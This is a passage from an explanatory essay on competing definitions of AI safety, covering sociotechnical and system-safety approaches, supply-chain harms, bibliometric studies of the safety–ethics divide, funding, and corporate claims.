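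The argument that work on extinction risk distracts from work on discrimination is right only if the two compete for the same resources. A donor who fears extinction might otherwise have given the money to pandemic research, in which case work on discrimination loses no funding. The argument is stronger for politicians' time, which is more clearly limited. The objection that a broad definition is too vague applies to both sides, since "alignment with human values" gives an engineer no more guidance than "justice" does.

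### Power, legitimacy and justice

Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that an AI system can have problems other than harm. They note that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. People may also be entitled to an explanation of a decision even if the explanation prevents no harm, and accountability often aims at justice for people a system has already harmed.

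Suppose a city replaces the staff of its benefits office with a program that makes half as many mistakes. Nobody voted for the change, the program gives no reasons for its decisions, and claimants cannot appeal. Fewer people lose money they are owed, so the city has reduced harm. Many residents would still object that the city had no right to govern them this way.

If every wrong counts as a harm, including the loss of a right to appeal, AI safety expands to include most of AI ethics, and the definition explains less about what unites the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include the private concentration of power in AI safety. This is consistent with their concession only if safety researchers study the damage that concentrated power does and leave the question of who should hold it to others.

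Under their account, AI safety research also mostly assumes that an outcome is harmful and that somebody can measure it. Work that challenges those assumptions often falls outside the field. Yet whoever decides whether losing a place on a shortlist is a harm also decides whether safety researchers should try to prevent it, so the field depends on a political judgement that it does not study.

A government can define AI safety broadly enough to cover every kind of risk and still not ask who should decide whether to use AI at all. In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US Vice President, said that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, observes that her speech still centred policymaking on "safe AI".

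### Safety as a property of the whole system

Some researchers think the main fault in AI safety is that people look for the causes of harm in the wrong place. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a *sociotechnical* approach can limit the dangers of advanced AI. Such an approach involves studying an AI system together with the people, organisations and setting around it. According to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Lazar wants to combine deep technical work with an understanding of incentives and power.

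Their position concerns methods more than the range of harms, so it is compatible with a focus on catastrophe. If competition leads a company to release a dangerous model before testing it properly, the company's incentives are as much a cause of any resulting disaster as the model's behaviour.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar view through the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in systems controlled by software. Her first lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe applies it to software that predicts crime, where the whole system can discriminate even if every component works as specified. Engineers may remove a measurable bias from the model's output, but officers can still use their discretion to arrest more people in neighbourhoods they already police heavily. Those arrests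 then become data for the next version of the model.

Following Leveson, Dobbe says that a controller, whether a person or a program, needs a goal that includes safety limits, the ability to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate model of the process it controls. He uses these four requirements to analyse the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. A risk classification system used illegitimate information about people, lacked adequate safeguards and did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. Testing only the classifier's accuracy would not have revealed that danger.

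Leveson also doubts that probabilities are the best way to understand safety, which puts Dobbe at odds with Guide 51. Dobbe prefers constraints that the whole system must satisfy, for example that no family loses its benefits before an official has heard its side. Such a rule protects people even when nobody can estimate the error rate. But it also delays action against real fraud, so somebody still has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

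The wider the system, the harder it is to say who is responsible for it. Dobbe suggests that designers draw the boundary around conditions they have some control over, and that institutions such as regulators deal with the rest. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject a narrower version of safety engineering, the Engineering Conception, partly because it excludes proposals for regulating AI. Dobbe avoids this objection by treating regulation as part of the engineering problem. Their other objection still applies, because his methods are of little use for deciding whether an intelligent agent would seek power.

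Dobbe's approach can also address part of the legitimacy problem. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an earlier paper he co-wrote, argues that any technological system is political and that its safety for everyone affected requires citizens to take part. It proposes formal channels for dissent before, during and after decisions about a system's values. In the city with the automated benefits office, these channels would have let residents object before the change.

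### Safety along the supply chain

In *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) widen the system further, arguing that safe use also requires safe creation and safe operation along the whole supply chain. In this positioning paper for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports engineering safety, they call safety in AI an "emergent and disputed" concept.

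They base this on a review of 333 sources about infrastructure, workers and the environment. In every area they reviewed, the harms of AI fell disproportionately on people with little influence over it, such as badly treated data labellers in poorer countries and communities whose water is polluted by mining. The sources include news reports and social media posts as well as academic research, so the review is better evidence of the range of harms than of how often they occur.

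Coldicutt and colleagues want organisations to use their power as buyers. A hospital could refuse to buy a dosing program unless the supplier disclosed where its training data came from, how the data workers were treated and what environmental damage the program caused. Buyers might also prefer narrow systems, which may be easier to check than general-purpose ones.

Putting all of this under "safety" makes the term less informative. If the people who labelled the data worked in traumatic conditions, the dosing program would be unsafe in this sense even if it never suggested a wrong dose. As with privacy and fairness, the hospital would learn more from separate headings than from a single verdict.

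### How divided the researchers are

Several studies have tried to measure the division between AI safety and AI ethics. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, found through two academic databases and by following references. They sorted the risks into eight types. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that can make a system fail. Other groups covered attacks, poor monitoring and unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error. Few papers directly discussed existential risk.

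They conclude that AI safety is much broader than existential risk. They think that seeing it as only about existential risk may exclude researchers, mislead the public and make people who doubt the extreme predictions resist safety measures in general.

The review's search method partly explains this result. The search terms included every word beginning with "robust", which favours papers about noisy data. The search ended on 1 November 2023, included few preprints and left out online forums, where much discussion of catastrophic risk takes place. The review therefore shows that a large body of ordinary safety research exists, but not what people who call themselves AI safety researchers mostly work on.

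Roytburg and Miller studied how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then classified authors as safety, ethics or mixed, according to the keywords in their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. If the specialists had chosen partners at random, about half of collaborations would have done so.

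That figure seems to cover only the specialists. Roytburg and Miller separately report 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, and the three numbers are consistent if the calculation leaves out every collaboration with a mixed author. Mixed authors made up 51 per cent of the group. The label is loose, since a single keyword from the other list can be enough to classify an author as mixed, but there could still be a large middle group.

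Roytburg and Miller's other measurements are less clear-cut. Only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected through a chain of five or fewer collaborations, compared with 21.5 per cent if the labels had been random. But pairs of ethics researchers were connected this way even less often, at 15.0 per cent. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. With random labels the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of that dependence on a few people is a feature of the whole network.

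For their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier dataset, research laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The results cover the 3,536 papers with full text available.

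| Relationship to the other field | What the papers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little of either | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Combine concerns from both fields but hardly discuss the other field's positions | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Discuss the other field's positions and connect the two fields' problems | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Discuss the other field's positions but do not combine its concerns with their own | 32 |

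Disengagement accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers. The word suggests that their writers refused to discuss AI ethics, but the scores cannot show this. A paper about mislabelled images, for example, may have no reason to discuss the subject. The scoring was also difficult. The researchers' scores initially agreed with the model's at only 0.48 and 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, but the two sets were then no longer independent.

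Bridging papers were about three times as likely as disengaged ones to deal with moral reasoning. But none of the 59 bridging papers dealt with resistance to attacks, which was the subject of about a fifth of the disengaged papers. The two fields therefore overlap mostly on values and rarely on technical safeguards, where one field's solution can cause the problem the other is trying to solve.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, help to explain how a separate community formed. They argue that its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another and spread ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and from longtermism, which emphasises the distant future. For example, a student might join a reading group, take a job at an AI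 company and keep reading research on the same forums. The researchers studied this one community in depth and deliberately left out AI ethics, so their work cannot show whether that field is any less close-knit.

These studies can show that the researchers are divided, but none measured how much harm either field prevented, so they cannot show whether the division makes AI more dangerous.

### Funding, advice and what companies can claim

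The label "AI safety" affects who gets money. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, strengthened the community concerned with existential risk in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Foresight Review on the Safe Adoption of AI* had a grant of £180,000 to examine effects on workers, the environment and infrastructure. Both funders were paying for "AI safety", so a donor who supports it without defining it could finance either kind of work.

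How broadly AI safety is defined also affects whom governments listen to. Roytburg and Miller complain that landmark international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias and fairness. This criticism fits the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which left out bias, better than it fits the 2025 edition they cite. The choice of experts does not fully explain the omission. Bengio and colleagues list both Dan Hendrycks, who has emphasised long-term risks, and Roel Dobbe among the 2026 edition's informal reviewers. But the list does not show whose comments changed the text, and an expert on bias can contribute little once a report's scope excludes the subject.

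Companies can use the ambiguity to their advantage. Lazar and Nelson noted in 2023 that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current products. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a narrow definition lets developers talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. But a broad definition can be misused too. A developer whose model helps with cyberattacks could answer questions about safety by pointing to its progress in reducing offensive language.

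Vague claims may also expose a company to legal risk. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, British courts often take a supplier's assurances to imply that it carried out a proper analysis and had reasonable grounds for them. A company would reduce that risk by following Guide 51's advice to name the objective, because a court can check a stated refusal rate more easily than a claim that a chatbot is safe.
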